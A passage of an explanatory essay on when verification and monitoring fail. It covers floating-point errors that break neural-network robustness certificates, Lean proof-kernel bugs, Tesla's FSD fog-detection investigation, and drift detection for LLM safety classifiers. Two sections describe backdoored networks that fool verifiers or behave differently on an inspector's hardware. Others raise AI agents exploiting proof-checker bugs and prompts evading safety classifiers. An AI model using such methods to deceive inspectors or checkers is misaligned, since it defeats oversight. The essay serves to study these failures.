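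Lipschitz certification is much faster. It calculates a limit L on how quickly the margin can change as the input moves, and then checks that the margin is larger than L × ε. In this example L is 2 for Euclidean distance, so a margin of 0.8 proves robustness for any ε below 0.4.

### Where rounding comes in

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision has 53 binary digits, so around 10¹⁶ it can represent only even whole numbers. The sum 10¹⁶ + 1 is odd, and the computer rounds it to 10¹⁶. The order of operations therefore matters:

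(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

A neuron may add up thousands of products, and software libraries add them in the order that runs fastest on the hardware. On parallel hardware, the number of possible orders for one sum can grow exponentially with the number of terms.

In the notation of Li and colleagues, the exact network is the model m, and the program that runs on a chip is part of the real system w. The assumption A is that rounding never changes the class within the certified distance. If it does, neither the certificate nor the network's output shows it.

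### The first demonstrations

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested this assumption on networks that they had trained in an ordinary way to be robust. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and five implementations of the same network operations in the machine-learning library PyTorch. For each of 32 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 32 small color photographs from CIFAR-10, they adjusted the brightness until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched for a nearby image that the running network classified differently.

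They succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation. The success rate ranged from 8 of 64 for the most resistant implementation to 32 of 64 for an algorithm that runs faster but makes larger rounding errors. The search could thus show that a certificate was wrong for one implementation of a network but find no counterexample for another.

These images were deliberately adjusted to lie extremely close to the verifier's limit, so the 82 cases don't measure how often rounding would matter for ordinary images. Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, a verifier that uses looser bounds. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the adjusted ones, so its looser bounds prevented false proofs here. They then designed a network for which CROWN also gave incorrect results.

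Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, produced a much larger error by altering the network. They added a backdoor to a digit classifier, so that a faint pattern in the image made it give the wrong digit. The pattern was small enough to fit within the permitted distance of every test image, so the network could be fooled on all of them. MIPVerify reported that it could be fooled on 4.38 percent, the same figure as for the network without the backdoor. Accuracy on the unmodified test images also stayed at 98.11 percent, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor either.

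Anyone who controls a network's weights can therefore make its behavior on real hardware contradict its certificate. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes earlier research on backdoors triggered by the execution environment rather than the input, for instance by its numerical precision or the order in which it adds numbers. A network with such a backdoor could behave well on an inspector's computer and badly on the customer's.

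### Are these networks too artificial to matter?

One could reply that nobody trains such a network by accident, and Murray's experiments give this reply a good deal of support. They used a Lipschitz certifier that calculates with exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors itself. On three ordinarily trained networks, Murray took every test image that the certifier had approved at the standard distance, searched for a nearby image that the network classified differently, and found none. Counterexamples existed for other inputs, but at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the standard distances, which were between 0.141 and 0.3.

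Murray then altered the three networks to enlarge their rounding errors, which lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points. The digit classifier got 98.33 percent of test images right, down from 98.40 percent. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 digit test images, and the search proved 24 of those certificates false. It also refuted 204 certificates (2.5 percent of those issued) for the altered network trained on pictures of clothing and 370 (7.9 percent) for the one trained on CIFAR-10. The true counts may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

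So the certificates for the ordinary networks held up because the rounding errors, which the certifier never measured, happened to be small. Whether this is good enough depends on where the network came from. A company that trained its own classifier in single precision probably has little to fear from rounding. A regulator or customer who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept somebody else's network has more to fear, because the supplier may have a reason to mislead them, and this is arguably where certificates are most valuable.

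### Repairs and what they cost

Jia and Rinard reject fixed safety margins, such as verifying a distance of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because an adversary may be able to scale up the numerical errors until they exceed any such margin. Running the verifier at a higher precision than the network doesn't solve the problem either. Zombori and colleagues point out that a network's output could then depend on a rounding error that occurs in operation but not in the verifier.

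Zombori and colleagues' defense is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This did not affect their classifier's accuracy, but it disrupted the precise arithmetic that the backdoor needed. It permanently disabled the backdoor in about half of the cases. When the backdoor survived, the verifier detected it for 98.3 percent of test images. Both outcomes help an inspector who approves the changed network instead of the original. The defense takes little computation, but it addresses only one kind of attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

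Another approach is to remove the rounding errors. If designers restrict weights and intermediate values to a coarse grid, the computer can round each result to the nearest grid point, which removes any small error. The verifier and the network then calculate the same thing. However, this approach requires designers to use a restricted network, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training much less for these networks than for unrestricted ones.

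Murray keeps the ordinary network and adds the rounding error to the proof. The new check is

margin > L × ε + D

where D is an upper limit on how far rounding can shift the margin, for any input within ε. A larger L would not do the same job. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs however close they are, so no limit on its rate of change exists.

Fewer inputs pass as a result, but a developer can recover some of them before deployment by also running the network in double precision and measuring the actual rounding errors.

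| Test set | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, with worst-case rounding | Certified, with measured rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

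The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where the images have far more pixel values and the certified distance is smaller. As a result, D is on average slightly larger than L × ε for CIFAR-10, compared with 8 percent of L × ε for the 62-class EMNIST network. Network size does not explain the difference, because the two networks have the same architecture.

The check takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop, and it rejected every false certificate from Murray's experiments. ERAN is the only other public verifier Murray found that accounts for rounding and handles networks of this size. It kept only 1.3 to 70 percent of its verified accuracy on four of five image tasks, even though Murray counted its rounding errors in a way that favored it. Another option is to translate the network into ordinary program code and use software verifiers. According to Murray, the networks in the benchmark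 from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) have at most 170,000 parameters, and the software verifiers solve few of its problems.

Accounting for rounding did not reduce the number of inputs Murray's method certified in double precision, but in half precision the method certified none. Each half-precision operation can be off by one part in 2,048, so the errors in a sum of 3,072 products could in the worst case add up to 1.5. The method needs this figure to be far below 1. Many large models run at half precision or lower, so this work is still some way from covering them. It also assumes standard rounding, while some chips combine several operations into one or use their own rules.

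Jia and Rinard more modestly recommended stating which implementations a verifier's results cover. This takes almost no effort and would give the next engineer something to compare with the actual hardware. The Ariane 5 project lacked such a reference for the horizontal bias.

### What a proof checker leaves to trust

The certifier that Murray refuted had been formally verified. In 2025, Murray and two colleagues proved that it never certifies an input wrongly. That proof is still correct, but it applies only to networks that run in exact arithmetic, as they acknowledged at the time. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement is the one users need.

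The proof language Lean has the same limit. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A theorem about numbers doesn't depend on the behavior of any chip, so changing computers can't make it false. The user must still trust the axioms, the kernel that checks the proof, and the match between the formal statement and the intended one.

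In November 2026, mathematicians had an unusually good reason to examine all three. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct and explained why. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

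#### The statement

The communities used four criteria from Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the proof. They asked whether the statement was right, whether the code compiled, whether the code proved that statement, and whether the proof was valid.

Xena's post gives an example of a wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a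 reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

The formal Riemann hypothesis is short. It concerns the zeta function ζ, which takes complex numbers as inputs:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

This definition was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had checked it there. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that formalized it. The wording predates the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

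The communities also had to check that Alpöge's library did not prove a different statement under the same name. They wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the statement matched the theorem in the library. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compared the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof with the official versions and found them identical, byte for byte, which rules out an unnoticed change to the definition of ζ.

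Other theorems are much harder to check in this way. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

#### The axioms

Sutherland had Lean list the axioms behind the Riemann proof and found only the three standard ones, which most of Mathlib relies on. One of them is the axiom of choice, which mathematicians have used for over a century. The list also shows that the proof did not rely on Lean's compiler. Trail of Bits had described a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the compiler made possible.

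#### The kernel

Trust in the kernel was a current concern, because Lean's had accepted a false proof four months earlier. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1.

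De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof got through because of two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a small example of the bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied the relevant part of the design. Using lean4lean alongside the kernel therefore gave no protection against that bug, just as having two navigation units on Ariane 5 gave no protection against an error they shared.

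Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was skeptical of independent checkers. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and compared using one to towing a spare car that breaks down too. De Moura's account, published two days later, reports that a search with a cybersecurity AI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Researchers found these bugs by looking for them, rather than in false proofs that somebody had presented as real, so Paulson's observation may still stand. But the results show that a separately written checker can catch mistakes that the kernel misses.

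By November, Lean's developers had a stronger tool called con-leche, a proof checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote it under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people had begun to worry that AI agents might exploit a kernel bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to.

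Con-leche accepted the full Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and an up-to-date nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one construction in the proof. Sutherland recorded this as neither a pass nor a rejection, the "unknown" state that Gopinath recommends for monitors. Lean's own kernel was still running that evening but had accepted the proof by the time of the communities' statement. All these programs checked an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, so malicious instructions in the original files could not have interfered with the checks.

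*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists the assumptions behind con-leche's guarantee. Its proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and relies on Lean's official kernel having checked it correctly. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could also corrupt the result, and the compression library described earlier shows that such bugs occur. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, with a proof that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Con-ron also accepted the Riemann proof. A false proof would have needed to exploit errors in both Lean's and Rust's compilers or runtimes, and in several separately written checkers.

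## Tesla's degradation detection and driving in poor visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies entirely on cameras and has no second source of information about the road ahead. Fog, dust and low sun can block the cameras' view, so Tesla added a degradation detection system, software meant to notice the problem and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether this software fails in those conditions.

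### Operational design domains

An operational design domain, the driving industry's version of a domain of validity, is the set of conditions in which engineers intend a driving system to work. The J3016 standard, from the engineering body SAE International, defines it to include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

In 2023, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Mercedes-Benz a permit for Drive Pilot, a system that could drive on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit ruled out city streets, construction zones, and heavy rain or fog.

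J3016 also distinguishes driver assistance from automated driving. Drive Pilot is an automated system, so it must detect when it is about to leave its operational design domain and prompt the driver to take over. FSD is driver assistance, so a person has to watch the road throughout and notice when the system reaches the limit of its domain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter to Tesla, suggested that drivers in four crashes may not have known that they were responsible for selecting the operational design domain.

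A sensible minimum for visibility depends on speed, because a car should be able to stop within the distance visible ahead. The table assumes braking at 5 m/s² and compares a car that brakes as soon as a stationary obstacle comes into view with one whose driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, a reaction time that US road designers commonly use.

| Distance visible | Highest safe speed, immediate braking | Highest safe speed, driver reacts in 2.5 seconds |
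|---|---|---|
| 50 meters | 50 mph | 29 mph |
| 100 meters | 71 mph | 48 mph |
| 200 meters | 100 mph | 76 mph |

At any given speed, then, a system that relies on a person to brake needs a stricter visibility limit than one that brakes by itself.

### Why the detector matters more without radar

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021 and introduced the degradation detection system at the same time. Radar can detect a vehicle through fog that hides it from a camera. Without radar, the driver is the only backup, so safety depends on a person responding in time, as it did on the 737 MAX.

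Drivers need a warning even when they can see the fog for themselves, because they don't see what the cameras see. Glare from a low sun might wash out a camera's image while the driver, behind a sun visor, still has a reasonable view and no reason to suspect that the car has lost track of the vehicle ahead. Even an attentive driver could therefore misjudge how well the system is working.

### From four crashes to nine

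NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17, 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, all with FSD engaged. In one, a Tesla in Rimrock, Arizona, killed a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car after a rear-end collision. CBT News reports that the Tesla's driver was struggling with sun glare and has not faced charges.

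NHTSA first asked whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. By the time it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026, it had narrowed its focus to the degradation detection system and whether drivers get a warning early enough to act. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, including one death and one injury. NHTSA also planned to analyze six more recent incidents that might be related.

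NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle in its path or never detected it.

A warning at the last moment is almost useless. At 30 m/s (67 mph), a car travels 60 meters if the detector takes two seconds to recognize the fog, another 75 meters while the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, and 90 more while braking, for a total of 225 meters. In its latest letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for each part of this delay separately, starting from when the fog or dust first comes into view.

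### How much the crashes can establish

NHTSA has not found that FSD is defective. It calls the problem an "alleged defect" and writes that the available data "raise concerns". The crash reports also can't be used to estimate how often the detector fails, because crashes are more likely when a warning is late or missing. Even a detector that caught nearly every dangerous case of glare could have a poor record in a sample of crashes. Estimating the miss rate would also require counting the times the detector warned correctly and nobody crashed.

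There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have caused under-reporting during part of the period. A lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, as with the Patriot batteries that had no data recorders.

Tesla might have most of the missing figures. In one of the 24 requests in its July letter, NHTSA asks about the data and performance of two versions of the detection software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each version, the agency wants the threshold, the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, and the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in the training and test data. The number of examples matters because a detector can do well on a large test set that hardly includes the conditions in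 which the crashes happened.

NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether the system missed more real cases as a result. If the detector checks once a minute, a false-positive rate of 1 percent means a false warning about every 100 minutes of driving, and people would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Raising the threshold reduces false warnings, but some real ones will come later or not at all.

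In 2024, Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asks Tesla to explain the change and provide any studies of its effect on drivers. A less prominent alert may be reasonable if most alerts are minor, but a driver looking away from the screen could easily miss it.

### Tesla's account

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if it had been installed. This could mean anything from a slightly earlier warning to an avoided crash, so by this analysis the update might have prevented at most three of the incidents. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it.

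Tesla has also announced a different remedy, saying on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance from glare. NHTSA describes this statement in a filing with the same title and date that closed the first phase of the investigation. The phrase appears to mean using a camera's raw readings before image processing discards some of the detail. This could well help with glare, but it can't recover a scene from a pixel that has already reached its maximum reading, or light that dust has blocked. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and has also asked whether Tesla adjusted the detector's thresholds because of photon counting, since a threshold chosen for one kind of image may be wrong for another.

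Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to a news story posted by FIPA about a separate FSD investigation. Tesla has been less cautious in its advertising. NHTSA's July letter lists a post in which Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and one in which its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to someone who had written that the system struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed these posts would see no reason to switch the system off in fog.

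Much of Tesla's explanation is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later response that has no public version.

NHTSA considers one document Tesla submitted, "Radar Saves Us", particularly relevant to the detector's design and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using only cameras, and has asked for all related tests and internal messages. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets this request as aimed at the decision to remove radar. That seems plausible, but the title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded or whether they were right.

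### The investigation since March 2026

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", individual crashes and the effort to reduce false detections.

By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of its investigation. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) explains that the engineering analysis could provide the basis for seeking a recall. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically finishes this stage within 18 months, which would mean by around September 2027.

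### Judging visibility from the same images

Tesla has not publicly explained how its degradation detector works, and NHTSA is still asking it to. But FSD senses the road only with cameras, so the detector very likely estimates visibility from the same images that fog or glare has degraded.

Degradation is hard to detect because a degraded image can look normal. In uniform fog, contrast falls by a constant factor with each meter of distance. If it halves every 25 meters, a lane marking 10 meters away keeps 76 percent of its contrast, while a car 100 meters away keeps 6 percent and one at 150 meters less than 2 percent. The lane markings the system needs for steering look fine, but a car farther ahead has almost disappeared. Glare can also hide a car while leaving most of the image clear. A car 100 meters away appears about one degree wide, twice the width of the sun, so a small bright patch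 can cover it.

If fog completely hides a car, the camera records the same image as it would on an empty road in the same fog. A program that receives only this image must give the same answer in both cases, so it can't tell whether there is a car. It can try to estimate how far away a car would still be visible, but this requires objects at known distances in the image, such as a row of lampposts, and an open desert road may have none.

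The shared input also makes ordinary test results misleading. Let M mean that the cameras miss a vehicle and S that the detector stays silent. The chance of both is

P(M and S) = P(M) × P(S given M)

Suppose the cameras miss one vehicle in 10,000, and the detector gives no alert in 2 percent of tests with degraded images. If the two failures were independent, they would coincide in 2 of every million encounters. But the cameras may tend to miss vehicles in thin haze, where the image still looks normal. If the detector gives no alert for half of the missed vehicles, the failures coincide in 50 of every million encounters, 25 times as many. Engineers therefore need to test the detector on scenes where the cameras missed something.

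A detector can be useful even when it shares its input with the driving system. People judge fog with the same eyes they drive with, and they usually notice when they can't see far. Mud on a lens or a large overexposed area is also fairly easy to recognize, and a car with several cameras can compare their views. The method is weakest when the same haze affects every camera and the images look normal.

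### Radar, self-tests and weather data

Radar waves are hundreds of times longer than fog droplets are wide, so they pass through fog with little loss, and sun glare doesn't affect radar. If radar detects a vehicle 60 meters ahead and the cameras show an empty road, the disagreement is a warning. This check assumes that the radar can recognize the vehicle, but many automotive radars have trouble telling a stopped car from a bridge or a metal sign. A car that braked at every disagreement would often brake unnecessarily.

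Newsday notes that other autonomous vehicles add lidar, which Musk has dismissed as unnecessary. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so it works in the dark and is less vulnerable to glare. But whether a second sensor fails independently depends on the cause of the failure, because fog and dust scatter laser light too and can make lidar and cameras fail together.

In a self-test, the car checks its cameras against something it already knows. If a map shows a large road sign 150 meters ahead and the cameras can't find it, visibility is probably less than 150 meters. The test assumes that the map is current, the car knows its position and no truck is blocking the sign. A simpler test that only looks for dirt on the lens or a broken sensor would pass in thick fog, because the camera itself is working.

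Weather data come from outside the car, so nothing that affects its cameras can corrupt the data. But they are too coarse for some of the conditions NHTSA describes. A weather station 10 kilometers away can record clear air while the dust behind a truck cuts visibility to 50 meters. Reports can also be missing or out of date. Glare is easier to predict because the car can calculate the sun's position from the time and its location and compare it with its heading, without using an image. This method would still give some false warnings when clouds or buildings block the sun.

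### When there is no driver to warn

These checks can all improve a warning, but a warning helps only if somebody can take over. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened a separate inquiry into how Tesla certified that these vehicles meet federal safety standards. The inquiry does not cover how they perceive the road in fog or glare.

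NHTSA had raised that question in May 2025, before Tesla's first robotaxi service began, when it asked how the planned vehicles would react to reduced visibility (Shepardson, 2025, *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan*). A driverless car has to slow down or stop by itself, and stopping in a traffic lane in fog exposes it to vehicles coming from behind. It therefore has to recognize the loss of visibility while it can still see far enough to find a safe place to stop.

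## Safety classifiers when the inputs change

Many developers put a safety classifier between users and a language model to score each prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 1. They trust the classifier because it did well on labeled test prompts, and they assume that future prompts will resemble those. New slang, another language or a popular trick for getting past the classifier can change the prompts over weeks without anyone noticing.

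A safety classifier's output doesn't reveal when a change in inputs makes it miss more harmful prompts, because it labels the ones it misses as harmless. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful prompts a day and the classifier catches 950. If a new phrasing gets half of those 950 through, the classifier flags 475 fewer prompts a day, but the same drop could occur because users sent fewer harmful prompts. Somebody has to read and label prompts to tell which happened. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that labels typically don't arrive in real time, so a periodic evaluation may find the problem only after days or weeks. Most prompts probably never get labeled.

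### Comparing two samples of scores

Without labels, engineers can still test whether recent inputs look like the reference data. The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this with the classifier's scores. For each value x, it takes the share of scores at or below x in each sample, and its result D is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

Suppose five reference prompts scored 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.30, and five recent prompts scored 0.04, 0.20, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95.

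| x | Reference scores at or below x | Recent scores at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.20 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.30 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.60 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.4 |

No other value gives a larger gap, so D is 0.6. Two samples of five scores from the same distribution differ by at least this much about 36 percent of the time. With 100 scores in each sample, a gap above 0.19 occurs by chance only about 5 percent of the time.

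False alarms accumulate when a monitor repeats the test with each new prompt. To account for this, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest D in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these values. In one experiment with samples of 100 scores, the threshold was 0.292. The betting tests described earlier for driving models can be used instead, but they were no more sensitive than this method when both had the same reference data.

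### Comparing internal representations

Two very different prompts can both score 0.05, so a test on scores can miss a change in what people write. A kernel test compares the classifier's internal representations instead, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each prompt. It measures the similarity of two representations with a kernel such as

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones, and σ sets what counts as distant. The test then computes the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

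MMD² = (average k within the reference sample) + (average k within the recent sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples)

Suppose each representation is a single number, σ = 1, the reference sample is 0 and 1, and the recent sample is 3 and 4. The similarity within each sample is 0.61 and the average similarity between them is 0.04, so MMD² is 0.61 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.04, or about 1.13. The expected value is zero when both samples come from the same distribution. Leong shuffled and split reference data 1,000 times and set the alarm threshold at the value that 95 percent of the splits stayed below.

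This test detected the change in all 120 of Leong's streams that included one, using the first window that contained only new prompts. Its false-alarm rate was between 0 and 10 percent, depending on the classifier. Such a sensitive test will probably also react to harmless changes of topic.

### Changed data and lost accuracy

Both tests detect changes in the data, but not every change makes the classifier less accurate. Suppose a classifier is right on 98 percent of English prompts and 80 percent of prompts that mix languages. If the share of mixed-language prompts grows from 5 to 50 percent, accuracy falls from 97.1 to 89 percent. A classifier that is right on 98 percent of both kinds would stay at 98 percent, but a shift test could raise the same alarm. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same, which a test on the inputs alone can't detect. This can happen if the developer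 forbids a kind of request that used to be acceptable.

In spring 2020, many US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent.

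Hospitals had canceled elective surgeries, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to about 14 percent without any additional alerts. The other 410 alerts a day could have come from very ill COVID-19 patients, from mistakes by the model, or from both. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell which from their figures. They add that even accurate alerts might have been of limited use, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures mainly for bacterial infections.

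The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. The nurses would have had much less to notice if the model had begun to miss patients instead.

Hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis, so researchers can measure afterwards how much accuracy a model has lost. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measured this loss for a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, the model missed one more of the 11 sepsis cases and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89 patients. The performance of the Epic model's second version still varies by hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 across four health systems, along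 with many false alarms, and advises each institution to validate the model locally.

### What out-of-distribution detectors detect

Unlike shift tests, which compare batches of inputs, an out-of-distribution detector checks one input at a time, so a safety system could use it to send unfamiliar prompts to a human reviewer. Most such detectors reuse a classifier trained only on familiar data. Some flag an input if its features (the classifier's internal representation of it) lie far from those of the training data. Others flag it if the classifier gives no label a high probability.

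Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither signal shows whether an input comes from a different distribution. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network had not needed to learn to tell dogs from cats, so it gave them almost the same features. A distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

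Detectors that rely on uncertainty have a different weakness, because a classifier can be unsure about a familiar photograph that shows several objects and confident about an unfamiliar animal, such as a dog that resembles a cat. Li, Lu and colleagues tested detectors on 14 image models, with thresholds set to accept 95 percent of familiar images. On average, the uncertainty-based detectors also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images.

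They found that the usual repairs don't remove the problem:

- Training a network to be unsure about a set of outliers lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 percent.
- An extra "anything else" class works only if future surprises resemble the examples in that class.
- Methods that measure how unsure a model is about its own parameters become less useful as familiar training data accumulate.
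- Even with a very large model trained on internet-scale data, detectors that rely on its features could not avoid an error of over 5 percent on a difficult test.

Even a perfect model of the familiar data can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than a simpler rule. In one of their examples, familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats values far from 0 in either direction as suspicious, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Treating only large values as suspicious gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the unfamiliar values will appear.

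Benchmarks can also make the problem look harder than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes one whose "unfamiliar" test set included a class that the model had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The correction applies only to that benchmark and does not affect the argument about dogs and cats.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should discard wrong predictions, whatever distribution the input comes from. A classifier may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one, for example because it never learned a particular traffic sign in training. By this standard, it makes sense to measure the classifier's uncertainty about the label. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods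 tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs were generally worse at predicting errors, so the choice of standard also matters in practice.

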